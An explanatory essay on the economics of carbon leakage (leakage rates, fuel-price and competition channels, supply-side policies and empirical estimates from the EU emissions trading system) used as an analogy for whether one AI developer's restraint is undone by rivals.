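# Carbon leakage and unilateral climate mitigation as an analogy for capability leakage in AI

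## What is carbon leakage, and what claim about AI is modelled on it?

Carbon leakage is the change in greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere that a region's climate policy causes. In the usual case, one country taxes or caps its emissions and its trading partners do not. Its factories lose orders to foreign competitors, who burn more fuel to fill them, so some of the emissions the country cut reappear abroad. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so a country that counts only its own emissions will overestimate how much its policy has reduced warming.

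A similar worry comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. A company that thinks its next model may be dangerous could decide not to build it, but its competitors may build something equivalent, perhaps with less care. The company would then have given up its lead, and the dangerous model would still exist. Economists have been estimating carbon leakage for more than twenty years, and philosophers have argued about what people and countries owe when others keep polluting, so both literatures are obvious places to look for help with the AI case.

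### The leakage rate

The standard measure appears in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), by the United Nations panel that reviews climate research. It divides the increase in emissions outside the countries that act by the reduction inside them:

L = (rise in emissions elsewhere) / (cut at home)

Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries emit 30 tonnes more as a result. The leakage rate L is then 30/100 = 30%, and global emissions fall by 70 tonnes. A cut of C tonnes at home reduces global emissions by C × (1 − L) tonnes, so at a leakage rate of 100% global emissions don't change. Above 100%, the world emits more than it would have without the policy. This could happen if production moved from efficient factories to inefficient ones. The IPCC thought this unlikely, partly because heavy industries that trade across borders produced only 15–20% of industrialised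 countries' CO2, and partly because governments tend to shield those industries from the full cost of climate policy. The rate can also fall below zero, which economists call negative leakage. This can happen if a country's policy leads its firms to develop a cleaner technology and foreign firms then adopt it, so that emissions fall in both places.

How much leakage is too much depends on politics as well as arithmetic. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, considers the same 100-tonne cut and supposes that emissions elsewhere rise by 95 tonnes. Global emissions still fall by 5 tonnes, but few politicians would want to defend the policy. If 20 or 30 tonnes leak, most of the environmental benefit remains, but the policy may still fail politically if public debate focuses on the leaked tonnes.

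A leakage rate compares the cut in emissions at home with the increase abroad, and both are measured against the emissions expected without the policy. IPBES's *leakage effect*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reproduces a 2014 IPCC definition that measures the cut "relative to a baseline". For the increase, if foreign emissions would have grown by 50 tonnes anyway and in fact grow by 80, leakage is 30 tonnes. Nobody can observe the 50, so every leakage rate is an estimate. The same definition applies at any scale from a single project to a world region, which makes the idea easier to apply to a single company.

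Resources for the Future distinguishes leakage of carbon from leakage of production or investment. People often conflate them because help for domestic industry is easier to defend on environmental grounds. Suppose a carbon price closes a steelworks that emits 100 tonnes, and a foreign plant running on hydropower makes the same steel, which adds 20 tonnes to its own emissions. All of the production has leaked, but only 20% of the carbon. The town that had the steelworks has good reason to care about the lost production, but the effect on the climate depends on how much carbon leaked.

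### Emissions trading and unequal carbon prices

Much of the research on leakage concerns emissions trading systems (ETSs). A government sets a limit on total emissions from, say, power stations and steelworks, and issues permits that add up to the limit. Each firm needs a permit for every tonne it emits, and firms can trade permits. If a permit costs €60, a firm that can cut a tonne for €20 will make the cut and sell its spare permit. A firm whose cheapest cut costs €100 will buy one. Total emissions stay within the limit, and the cheap cuts happen first.

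The European Union has run the best-known ETS since 2005. It issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the limit, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, according to the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026). That figure covers only emissions inside the scheme. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) points out that increases elsewhere can offset part of an ETS's emissions cuts, because production moves or fuel gets cheaper on world markets.

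Carbon leakage matters mainly because countries charge different prices for carbon. The Paris Agreement leaves climate policy to each national government, which is why some countries have gone further than others, according to the German Environment Agency's *Approaches to Carbon Leakage in Carbon Pricing Policies* (2025). The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, leaving about 70% with no direct price. Developing countries generally charge less than rich ones, as Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* reports.

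Emissions trading systems (ETSs) also differ in what they limit. ICAP's *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), a yearly survey by a partnership of governments, lists 41 ETSs in force. About half of them, including China's, limit emissions per unit of output and set no fixed total. Carbon prices can also fall or disappear. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that Canada dropped its federal charge on fuel in April 2025. A manufacturer in a country with a high carbon price therefore pays for emissions that would be free for many of its competitors.

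### The same claim about AI

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such systems, wanted to define the frontier by a developer's aim of producing new and broad capabilities, so that regulators could act before anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous.

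Suppose one of these companies practises unilateral restraint, meaning that it slows down or stops without any assurance that the others will do the same. The claim modelled on carbon leakage is that rivals will supply what it withholds. Felstead (2026), who works on antitrust law and AI, states this without qualification in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writing that a single lab pausing its frontier work "would accomplish little". Anthropic made a similar remark about unilateral pauses in the same month. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, makes a national version of the claim in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. It argues that banning new data centres in the United States alone would not stop others from developing superintelligence and would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

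Capability leakage is the dangerous AI capability that rivals gain, or gain sooner, because one developer holds back. Like the baseline in the carbon definition, the word "because" excludes what would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer could release a model today that can break into most computer networks, and its nearest rival is twelve months behind. The developer holds back, and its customers and some of its engineers move to the rival, which then builds such a model in six months. Leakage has cut the delay from holding back from twelve months to six.

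If the rival had been only one month behind, restraint could not have gained more than a month, even if the rival did not speed up at all. People who say "someone else will build it anyway" may mean that rivals are close behind or that rivals will react to restraint, but only the reaction is leakage in the economists' sense.

### Two premises

When used as an argument against restraint, the AI claim has two premises. The empirical premise is that rivals would undo most of what a developer's restraint achieved. The moral premise is that, if so, the developer has no duty to hold back. It is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. Felstead describes how each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

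But someone can accept either premise and reject the other. A researcher who accepts the empirical premise but rejects the moral one might be convinced that rivals would replace a withheld model within weeks, and still refuse to work on it because they think nobody should build something they expect to kill people, even if others would. A second researcher might agree that nobody has a duty to make a pointless sacrifice, but think that rivals are years behind and would stay there. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly should change the second researcher's mind, but it doesn't address the first researcher's objection.

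The evidence for the empirical premise is thin so far. *Can progress be stopped*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, attacks it using elementary economics. If AI research becomes more expensive, people will do less of it, and this probably holds even if only one major power raises the cost. For the policy to speed up AI overall, other countries would have to accelerate by more than the amount lost, that is, leakage would have to exceed 100%. That seems right, but a developer who doubts the value of restraint does not need to show that it backfires, because a leakage rate of 90% would be discouraging enough. The post replies that a five-year delay would be well worth having even if the rest of the world pressed on, though it offers no data on how long the delay would be.

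*America First*, an essay on whether coordination among American labs alone could slow the frontier, acknowledges that its case is speculative. It proposes measuring what share of each new model from a lab outside the United States derives from capabilities that American models had already made public. If the share is high, American restraint would slow foreign labs too, and capability leakage could even be negative. If it is low, foreign labs would continue much as before.

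### Smallness and replacement

The moral premise is one of two excuses that are easy to confuse. A man who takes a short cut across a newly sown lawn does no visible damage, but a hundred people doing the same would leave a strip of mud. If he says his crossing makes no difference, he is using the smallness argument, that his act is permissible because his contribution is too small to affect the harm.

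Someone asks a locksmith to open the door of a home where they plainly do not live. She knows that the locksmith across the street will take the job if she refuses. If she opens the door and says that the burglary would have happened regardless, she is using the replacement argument, which is that an act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do the same. Her contribution is large, because the burglary could not happen without a locksmith.

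The two excuses need different answers. One can reply to the man on the lawn by adding up the footprints, or by arguing that each crossing does a little damage. Neither reply works against the locksmith, who can admit that opening the door does serious harm and still say that refusing would prevent none of it. Her refusal sends the job to a competitor, whereas the man's decision to walk round the lawn doesn't lead anyone else to cross it.

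Philosophers writing about climate change first asked whether it can be wrong for one person to drive or fly when the trip makes no noticeable difference to the climate. Leakage raises a different question, which is whether it can be wrong to emit what others would emit instead. Politicians often use both excuses in the same speech, saying that their country produces only 1% of the world's emissions and that if it closes its steelworks, China will make the steel. The strength of the second excuse depends on the leakage rate. At a rate of 30%, others would emit 30 of every 100 tonnes the country cut, so the excuse covers only those 30.

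A frontier developer can hardly argue that it is too small to matter, since there are only a handful of such companies and each has a large effect on what AI can do. People in the industry instead say "we can't slow down because someone else will do it anyway", in the words of a commenter on the LessWrong post *How to think about slowing AI*, who thinks this is probably wrong.

### Has anyone published the comparison?

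There seems to be no published work that applies the economics of carbon leakage at any length to an AI developer that chooses to hold back. There is published work on the restraint itself. For instance, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses the term "capability restraint" and argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably practise a good deal of it.

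Texts that mention both AI and carbon leakage are usually about actual carbon emissions. The German Environment Agency's *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, for example, is about whether carbon prices on electricity push data centres, and their emissions, to other countries. Christoph compares carbon markets with AI governance and proposes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, but does not discuss leakage. He warns against pushing the analogy too far, because "compute is not harm".

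Other writers describe something like leakage, mostly under different names and nearly always as a response to law. *Frontier AI Regulation* raises the possibility that strict rules would drive AI companies to laxer jurisdictions. OpenAI has warned of this, calling it "regulatory arbitrage". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes that warning to criticise the idea that safety rules cause too much delay. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, do use the word "leakage", to describe firms shifting data centres, model training or reported profits to places with lower taxes. They add that taxes on consumption would be harder to escape this way than taxes on data centres.

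The closest match is *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which coins the term "AI leakage" and explicitly compares it to carbon leakage. The paper proposes an ETS for the computing that AI companies do to serve their customers, to make them more efficient. It argues that companies would move abroad if they had to buy their permits, so the government should give the permits away, as several carbon markets do. This is leakage of production, like a steelworks closing and reopening in another country, because the company that moves keeps its models and continues to run them. In capability leakage, a careful company stays where it is but stops developing a model, and a different company, which may be less careful, builds it.

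## How can one country's cuts raise emissions elsewhere?

A climate policy can change emissions elsewhere through several channels at once. Chen and colleagues distinguish five: competition between producers, energy prices, the spread of technology, changes in income, and gaps in the policy's coverage. Most concern about leakage is about competition and energy prices, while the spread of new technology tends to reduce emissions elsewhere. Foreign governments may also change their policies in response, but most models of leakage hold those policies fixed.

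### Competition between producers

Suppose a steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel, and a permit to emit one tonne costs €60. Unless it cuts its emissions, its steel costs €120 a tonne more to make, while a rival in a country without a carbon price pays nothing extra. If the steelmaker passes the cost on, some customers will switch to the rival. If it absorbs the cost, it earns less on each tonne and has less reason to keep producing.

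At first the rival can only run its existing furnaces harder. But when the steelmaker's own furnaces wear out, its owners may build the replacements abroad. Chen and colleagues call this investment leakage. It is harder to reverse than a lost order because a new steelworks will run for decades.

How much production moves depends on how easily customers can switch. *Carbon Leakage with International Technology Spillovers* (Gerlagh and Kuik, 2007) describes an extreme case in which two countries make an energy-intensive product and buyers don't care which country it comes from. Each country gets its fuel from its own domestic market, and one taxes carbon. Production then shifts to the untaxed country until fuel there costs as much as taxed fuel in the other. If the untaxed country can't extract any more fuel, the added demand only raises the price, and its emissions don't change. If it can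 extract unlimited amounts at a constant price, its emissions rise by as much as the taxing country's fall, and leakage is 100%.

### Cheaper fuel

When a country burns less oil, the world price of oil falls, and people elsewhere buy more of it. Emissions would leak this way even if no factory lost orders to foreign competitors.

The size of this effect depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by one percent. Let s be the share of the world's fuel that foreigners use, e the elasticity of their demand (ignoring its minus sign), and h the elasticity of world supply. Now suppose the country makes a small cut in its fuel use and the world price falls by x percent. Foreign users buy e·x percent more fuel, which is s·e·x percent of world consumption. Producers extract h·x percent less. Every barrel the country gives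 up must either go to a foreign user or stay in the ground, so the cut is equal to s·e·x + h·x. The leakage rate is the share that foreign users take:

L = s·e·x / (h·x + s·e·x) = s·e / (h + s·e)

Suppose the world burns 1,000 barrels a day, 800 of them abroad, so s = 0.8. Let e = 0.5 and h = 1. If the country cuts its use by 14 barrels, the price falls by 1%. Foreign users buy 0.5% more, which is 4 barrels, and producers pump 1% less, which is 10 barrels. Leakage is 4/14, or about 29%.

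If h = 0, producers sell the same amount of fuel whatever the price. The price then falls until foreign users have bought all the fuel the country gave up, so leakage is 100%, even if foreign demand responds only slightly to price. If h is infinite, the slightest fall in price makes producers cut back, so the price doesn't change. Foreign users have no reason to buy more, and leakage is zero. Real fuels are somewhere in between. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) puts coal near the zero-leakage end, because its world price depends mainly on the cost of mining it.

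Under the formula, leakage also falls as more countries join the cuts. If the countries that cut used half of the world's fuel, s would be 0.5 and leakage would fall to 20%.

Gerlagh and Kuik derive the same formula and notice that it and their model of competition give opposite predictions. When fuel supply responds strongly to price, there is less leakage through energy prices but more through competition between factories. They use this difference to find out what drives leakage in computable general equilibrium models, which economists use to predict leakage by simulating how prices and production adjust across whole economies. In 17 published simulations, leakage fell as the elasticity of fuel supply rose, which fits the energy-price channel. The same happened when Gerlagh and Kuik ran one such model 100 times with different parameters. Those runs also produced more leakage when buyers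 switched readily between domestic and imported energy-intensive goods, so competition played some part as well. These results are evidence about the models, whose builders chose the elasticities, and don't settle which channel matters more in real economies.

### Gaps in coverage and changes in income

Fuel can also become cheaper for people inside the country that acts. *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition* (Sarkis, 2026) simulates a closed economy that caps emissions from firms but not households. Firms buy less fossil energy, so its price falls for a while, and households use more of it than they would if the cap covered everyone. The energy-price formula still works for this internal leakage if s is the share of fuel used by everyone the policy leaves out, wherever they live. Emissions can also leak between American states. If some states cap emissions from their power stations,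 they may import electricity from states that don't.

In Sarkis's simulation, a cap on firms alone costs people less than one that covers everybody and has the same long-run target, as long as the government phases in the firms-only cap gradually. Firms cut their emissions more, and households keep more of their heating and transport. If the government imposes the cap all at once, firms cannot adjust in time and the advantage disappears.

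The effect of the income channel is the hardest to determine. Cheaper oil leaves oil-importing countries with more money to spend, some of it on things that cause emissions, and oil exporters with less. The net effect could be to raise or lower emissions, depending on who gains and what they buy. Gerlagh and Kuik consider changes in the size of economies negligible here compared with changes in what those economies produce and how they produce it.

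### Leaving fuel in the ground

A country can also cut its supply of fuel instead of its demand, by closing oil wells or refusing to license new ones. In 2021 Denmark and Costa Rica launched an alliance whose core members promise to stop issuing new oil and gas licences. Cutting supply raises the price of oil, so consumers everywhere use less, but other producers pump more, and this extra pumping is the leakage.

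Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the leakage rate for this case. In their formula it is the elasticity of world supply divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities. A producer who has decided to leave its fuel in the ground doesn't respond to the price, so it contributes nothing to the supply elasticity. Let s now be the other producers' share of world supply, h their supply elasticity, and e the elasticity of world demand. If the price rises by x percent, other producers add s·h·x percent to world supply and consumers use e·x percent less. Together these make up for the missing fuel, so

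L = s·h / (e + s·h)

With the same numbers as before, and other producers pumping 800 of the world's 1,000 barrels, the price rises by 1% if the country withdraws 13 barrels. Other producers then pump 1% more (8 barrels), and consumers use 0.5% less (5 barrels). The extra pumping replaces 8 of the 13 barrels withdrawn, so leakage is about 62%.

That is more than twice the rate for cutting demand, because the producers' response now works against the policy. When a country cuts demand, producers react to the lower price by leaving oil in the ground, which is what the country wanted. When it withdraws supply, they react to the higher price by replacing what it withdrew. The more responsive producers are, the better the first policy does and the worse the second does. With s = 0.8 and e = 0.5, the leakage rates are:

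| Supply elasticity (h) | Cutting demand | Withdrawing supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 29% | 62% |
| 2 | 17% | 76% |
| infinite | 0% | 100% |

If s is the same in both formulas, withdrawing supply leaks more than cutting demand whenever h is greater than e. Supply policies are not inherently leakier, because cutting demand leaks more if consumers respond to price more than producers do.

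Producers can respond more when they have more time. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 changes in oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019. Higher taxes mostly led companies to explore less, and had no detectable effect on output from existing conventional fields. This suggests that other producers can do little to replace withdrawn oil at first, but will replace more of it once higher prices have led them to find and develop new fields. The paper also simulates a tax increase of 20 percentage points on oil production in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and estimates leakage of 16–37% in the first five years and 58–82% by the end of the century. The lower figure in each range comes from assuming that consumers are more sensitive to price.

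When a country leaves oil in the ground, other countries are unlikely to replace every barrel, although opponents of the policy sometimes say they will. As Prest and colleagues point out, full replacement would require either that consumers ignore the price of oil completely or that other producers can supply any amount at the same price, and neither is plausible.

The economist Harold Hotelling's 1931 model implies that withdrawing supply causes no leakage. In the model, owners of a limited resource eventually extract all of it, and prices affect only when they do so. If other producers will pump all their oil anyway, they may pump it sooner, but they cannot replace the withdrawn oil in the long run. By the same reasoning, a cut in demand would achieve nothing in the long run, since somebody would eventually burn every barrel. Prest and colleagues reject the model for this purpose because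 it has little empirical support and because owners will leave some oil in the ground if alternatives become cheap enough.

Prest (2022), in *Partners, Not Rivals*, notes that critics bring up leakage much more often against supply policies than against demand policies, although both leak. The two kinds of policy push the world price in opposite directions, so a country that cut its production and consumption by the same number of barrels of oil would leave the price unchanged. Other countries would then have no reason to pump or burn more.

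### Dirtier and cleaner replacements

Both formulas measure leakage in barrels, but replacement output can be dirtier or cleaner than what it replaces. If it causes k times the emissions per unit, others add k·L tonnes for every tonne the country cuts, so the leakage rate for emissions is k·L. When the steelworks closes and a foreign plant running on hydropower replaces it, L = 100% and k = 0.2, so the leakage rate for emissions is 20%.

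A cut raises global emissions if k·L is greater than 1, where L is the leakage rate and k is how dirty the replacement is relative to what it replaces. The replacement would have to be more than 1.6 times as dirty at a leakage rate of 62%, and about 3.5 times as dirty at 29%.

For oil, k is rarely that high. Burning a barrel releases much the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever it came from, so most of the variation comes from extracting, processing and transporting it. Oil from Canada's tar sands is among the dirtiest, at about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gases a barrel over its whole life. Prest and colleagues estimate that leaving a barrel of it in the ground saves about 350 kilograms if a typical mix of the world's oil replaces it, and 280 kilograms if the replacement comes from other tar sands. The emissions leakage rates are therefore about 46% and 57%, and the whole difference is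 due to k. Global emissions fell in nearly 99% of their simulations. The exceptions generally required odd substitutions, such as tar sands alone replacing light oil.

Consumers also replace some of the fuel they give up with other energy. A driver who buys an electric car because petrol is expensive still causes emissions at a power station. Prest and colleagues put these at roughly a quarter to a third of a petrol car's emissions per mile, so the saving is smaller than the fall in oil use suggests, but still large.

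Backfire occurs more easily in a model of competition between factories. Gerlagh and Kuik cite one in which goods from different countries are perfect substitutes, so nearly all energy-intensive production can move to less efficient factories in countries without a carbon price.

### Negative leakage through clean technology

The best-known source of negative leakage is clean technology that spreads abroad, which Gerlagh and Kuik add to their energy-price model. When fuel becomes more expensive, firms use less of it, partly by means they already have and partly by developing new technology, which foreign firms can copy for free. The share of the reduction that comes from new technology is γ (gamma). Fuel is cheaper abroad, so firms there want to use more of it, but the copied technology also lets them make the same goods with less.

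Which effect is larger depends on γ and on the supply elasticity h. In one example, where foreign demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and h = 2, leakage becomes negative once γ exceeds about 28%. If h is only 0.1, γ would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. When producers sell almost the same amount of fuel at any price, somebody will burn it, however efficient their machines are. Clean technology can reduce global emissions only if producers respond to weaker demand by extracting less.

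Gerlagh and Kuik then added spillovers to a large simulation of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries. Leakage turned negative when γ was between 20% and 30%. It fell further if technology spread only from rich countries to poorer ones, which they think more realistic than equal exchange. China and India mattered most, since about half of the leakage occurred there and their emissions were unusually sensitive to imported technology. But Gerlagh and Kuik tested a range of values for γ rather than estimating it from data. They also acknowledge that political, institutional and cultural barriers can slow the spread of technology, so the result shows what would be enough for negative leakage but not how often it happens.

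*Carbon Leakage Revisited* (Di Maria and van der Werf, 2006) looks instead at what inventors choose to work on. In its model, two identical countries trade with each other, and only one caps its emissions. Inventors can develop machines for an energy-intensive industry or a labour-intensive one, and license them in both countries. The cap makes energy-intensive goods scarcer and more expensive, which gives inventors a reason to develop machines for that industry. But the cap also leaves less energy to run those machines, so inventors can expect to sell fewer of them.

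Di Maria and van der Werf compare this model with one in which inventors cannot choose their industry. Letting inventors choose almost always reduces leakage, by an amount that depends on the elasticity of demand for energy relative to labour (σ). If σ is exactly 1, the choice makes no difference. If σ is greater than 2, leakage is negative, because inventors shift so strongly to the labour-intensive industry that even the country without a cap finds it profitable to produce less energy. Di Maria and van der Werf don't claim to know whether σ is that high in practice, but they point out that energy in their model means fossil energy, which firms can replace more easily than energy as a whole.

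### Negative leakage through capital and labour

Leakage can be negative even without new inventions. Firms often need more capital and labour to cut their emissions. An electricity company that gives up coal, for instance, has to build wind turbines or gas plants. If the world's supply of capital and labour is fixed, other industries will have less of both, so they will produce and emit less. Fullerton and colleagues call this the abatement resource effect.

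One model has two sectors, which could be two countries or two industries in the same country. Each uses carbon and a clean input, which stands for capital and labour together. The total amount of the clean input is fixed, but it can move freely between the sectors. When a government raises the carbon tax on one sector, that sector's goods become more expensive and consumers buy more from the untaxed sector, which tends to raise the untaxed sector's emissions. The taxed sector also replaces carbon with the clean input, drawing some of it away from the untaxed sector, which tends to lower the untaxed sector's emissions.

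Leakage is positive if consumers can switch between the taxed and untaxed goods more easily than taxed firms can switch from carbon to the clean input, and negative if the reverse is true. In one example, consumers are reluctant to switch and the tax rises by 10%. Emissions in the untaxed sector then rise by about 1% if taxed firms can't replace carbon, but fall by about 4% if they can replace it very easily. Electricity is a plausible case for negative leakage, since households and businesses can't easily do without it and there are several cleaner ways to generate it. Steel is much less plausible, because buyers can get nearly the same product from abroad.

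The same economists, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, later qualified this result in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*. Whenever leakage is negative in their model, the tax makes people worse off before counting the benefit to the climate, so negative leakage doesn't mean the policy is cheap.

The original model also has no world market for fuel, so it leaves out the energy-price channel. Fullerton and colleagues argue that adding one would change total leakage without removing the abatement resource effect. That seems right, but total leakage could still be positive. A follow-up, *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?*, describes the model as a demonstration that negative leakage is possible and says it was not meant to be realistic. The model still gives economists a reason to distrust leakage estimates from models in which firms cannot replace carbon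 with other inputs, or in which capital and labour cannot move, because those models tend to overstate the leakage rate.

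## How much carbon leakage has been found?

Ex-ante studies use models to predict leakage before a policy takes effect, and ex-post studies use data to estimate it afterwards. Ex-ante studies usually predict moderate leakage, while most ex-post studies of Europe's carbon market have found little or none. The clearest signs of leakage in practice come from American electricity markets and from decisions about where to invest.

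The broadest review of this evidence is by Chen and colleagues, who searched two academic databases in May 2024 for English-language articles on emissions trading and carbon leakage. Out of 1,767 results, some of them duplicates, they kept 41 ex-ante and 38 ex-post studies. They then dropped the ex-post studies with a medium or high risk of bias, such as those that compared regulated firms with unsuitable unregulated ones, which left 23. They did not do a similar check on the ex-ante studies because there is no standard way to appraise models. Most of the studies are about the EU, the United States or China, so the review provides little evidence about other schemes.

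### What the models predict

Chen and colleagues could compare leakage rates from 25 of the ex-ante studies. The rates ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. The mean combines different policies, industries and kinds of model, so it isn't a forecast for any real scheme. Other things equal, computable general equilibrium models, which simulate whole economies, gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models. Many of the other models cover only the energy sector or a single heavy industry, so they leave out adjustments elsewhere in the economy that can reduce leakage. But two earlier reviews found higher leakage in the general equilibrium models, so this difference may depend on which studies a review includes.

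A single simulation can also produce very different leakage rates for one industry and for the whole economy. *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022) cites a model of an American carbon tax in which the leakage rate is 7% overall but nearly 60% for iron and steel.

Chen and colleagues found that, across the 217 estimates they analysed, a higher carbon price went with very slightly less leakage, although one might expect it to cause more. They caution that in many of the models the carbon price is a result of the simulation, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

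### Pooled results from past policies

For the ex-post studies, Chen and colleagues pooled results in four groups, according to what the researchers had measured:

| What might move out of the regulated area | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity generation | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions within firms | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
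| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, chance could easily explain the result, so the result is not statistically significant. Only the effect on investment is significant. When Chen and colleagues split the electricity studies by fuel, they also found a small but significant increase in coal-fired generation outside the regulated areas (0.05, interval 0.00 to 0.09). The increase in other generation was larger but too uncertain to be significant.

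These numbers are effect sizes, which measure how much something like imports or the number of foreign subsidiaries changed. A leakage rate compares the increase in emissions abroad with the cut at home, so the 1.07 for investment does not mean that 107% of the emissions cuts leaked. Suppose a scheme cuts emissions by 100 tonnes and raises the carbon embodied in imports (the carbon emitted in making them) by 3%. If imports previously embodied 1,000 tonnes, the increase is 30 tonnes and the leakage rate is 30%, but if they embodied 100 tonnes, the rate is only 3%. A small effect on trade can therefore mean substantial leakage if a region's imports embody a lot of carbon and the region has cut little at home.

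### European trade

In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence of leakage. If the EU's carbon market drove business to foreign factories, Europe should import more carbon, so they estimated the carbon embodied in traded goods and looked for a link with the costs that the scheme imposed. They tried four measures of how strict the scheme was, and looked at both net trade and trade between pairs of countries. A strong effect should have been visible, because the cost of carbon ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price in preliminary results for an earlier version of the paper.

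Their data, however, cover only 2004, 2007 and 2011. The scheme did not exist in 2004, and permits were nearly worthless by 2007, so 2011 is the only one of those years with a meaningful carbon price.

Kuusi and Wang used annual data from 2000 to 2018 on 60 countries and 14 industries. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from their size and the distance between them, to estimate how trade changed when only one of the two was in the EU's scheme. Imports into the scheme from outside were about 4% more carbon-intensive than they would otherwise have been. Their value was about 5% higher, though this estimate is less certain. In the published version, Wang and Kuusi (2024) conclude that leakage moderately increased the total carbon embodied in the EU's trade.

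It is hard to know how much of the 4% is leakage. The estimate counts cleaner exports the same way as dirtier imports, so some of the 4% could come from European factories becoming cleaner, which is the scheme's aim. The increase was also about the same size in each of the scheme's three phases, including the first, when permits were plentiful and cheap. If carbon costs had caused the increase, it should have grown as the scheme became stricter.

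A newer study, Wang (2025), *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, looked at sudden movements in the permit price around policy announcements, which are unlikely to result from economic growth or other things that also affect imports. After these movements, European industries bought more of their carbon-intensive inputs from eight emerging economies, including China and India. The share of these imports in all inputs rose by about 0.2 percentage points over two years, then returned to its earlier level. Wang did not measure emissions, so the result shows a temporary change of suppliers, not how much carbon leaked. Industries that emit little carbon reacted about as much as those that emit a lot, which is odd if carbon costs were the cause. Wang suggests that the effects may spread through supply chains.

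### Multinational companies

A company with factories both inside and outside Europe can respond to a European carbon price by making less in Europe and more elsewhere, without building anything new. If leakage happens easily, it should show up in companies like this. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,122 multinationals, including 261 with plants in the EU's emissions trading scheme. The data came from the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects companies' emissions data by region on behalf of investors.

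They calculated the share of each company's emissions that came from Europe and compared how it changed between 2007 and 2014 in regulated and unregulated companies. If regulated companies were moving their emissions abroad, their European share should have fallen more than that of unregulated companies. It did not, even among manufacturers in the industries the European Commission considered most at risk of leakage.

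A study can also find no leakage because its data are too noisy, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues worked out how much leakage they could have missed. The largest shift they could not rule out was 6% to 14% of the cuts that regulated companies made in Europe from 2008 to 2014, depending on which companies they included.

The results in tonnes are less precise. Relative to unregulated companies, the average regulated company's emissions fell by about 0.5 million tonnes a year in Europe and rose by about 0.1 million tonnes a year elsewhere. These figures imply leakage of about 20%, but the estimate for emissions elsewhere is so uncertain that the true rate could be zero or much higher.

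The 14% limit also applies only to leakage within companies. It doesn't cover the emissions that move when a European steelmaker loses an order to an unrelated Indian one, because neither company has shifted emissions between its own plants.

### Rising emissions outside the EU

By contrast, Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023), in the European Central Bank working paper *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, report that emissions increases elsewhere more than offset the cuts in the same regulated industries in the EU, which would mean leakage above 100%.

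One study used emissions data for 34 industries in 44 countries and regions from 2000 to 2016. It compared how emissions changed after 2005 in the kinds of industry that the EU's emissions trading scheme regulates and in other industries, both inside and outside the EU. Outside the EU, emissions from the kinds of industry the scheme regulates rose by about 5% relative to other industries. Inside the EU, they fell by about 1% relative to other industries, a difference of about 6 percentage points.

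The advantage of this method over the studies of trade and multinationals is that it counts all of an industry's emissions outside the EU, whichever company produced them and wherever the goods went. But the result is weak evidence that the EU's scheme caused the increase. China's steel and cement industries were growing very quickly in those years, and would have raised emissions outside the EU whatever Europe did. Böning and colleagues allowed for steady trends in each country and industry, but a boom that sped up after 2005 would still look like leakage. When they also let emissions follow different paths in regulated and unregulated industries, the increase outside the EU disappeared.

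The industry categories are broad as well. The regulated group includes all transport and storage, although the scheme covered little transport apart from aviation.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues have a better comparison group, because their regulated and unregulated companies operated in the same world economy. If Chinese demand for steel raised everyone's emissions outside Europe, that would not by itself create a difference between the two groups. Their study is therefore better evidence of what the scheme caused, though it covers only one way for emissions to leak. The bank's paper covers more of the world's emissions but can't separate leakage from growth that would have happened anyway.

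### Electricity in the United States

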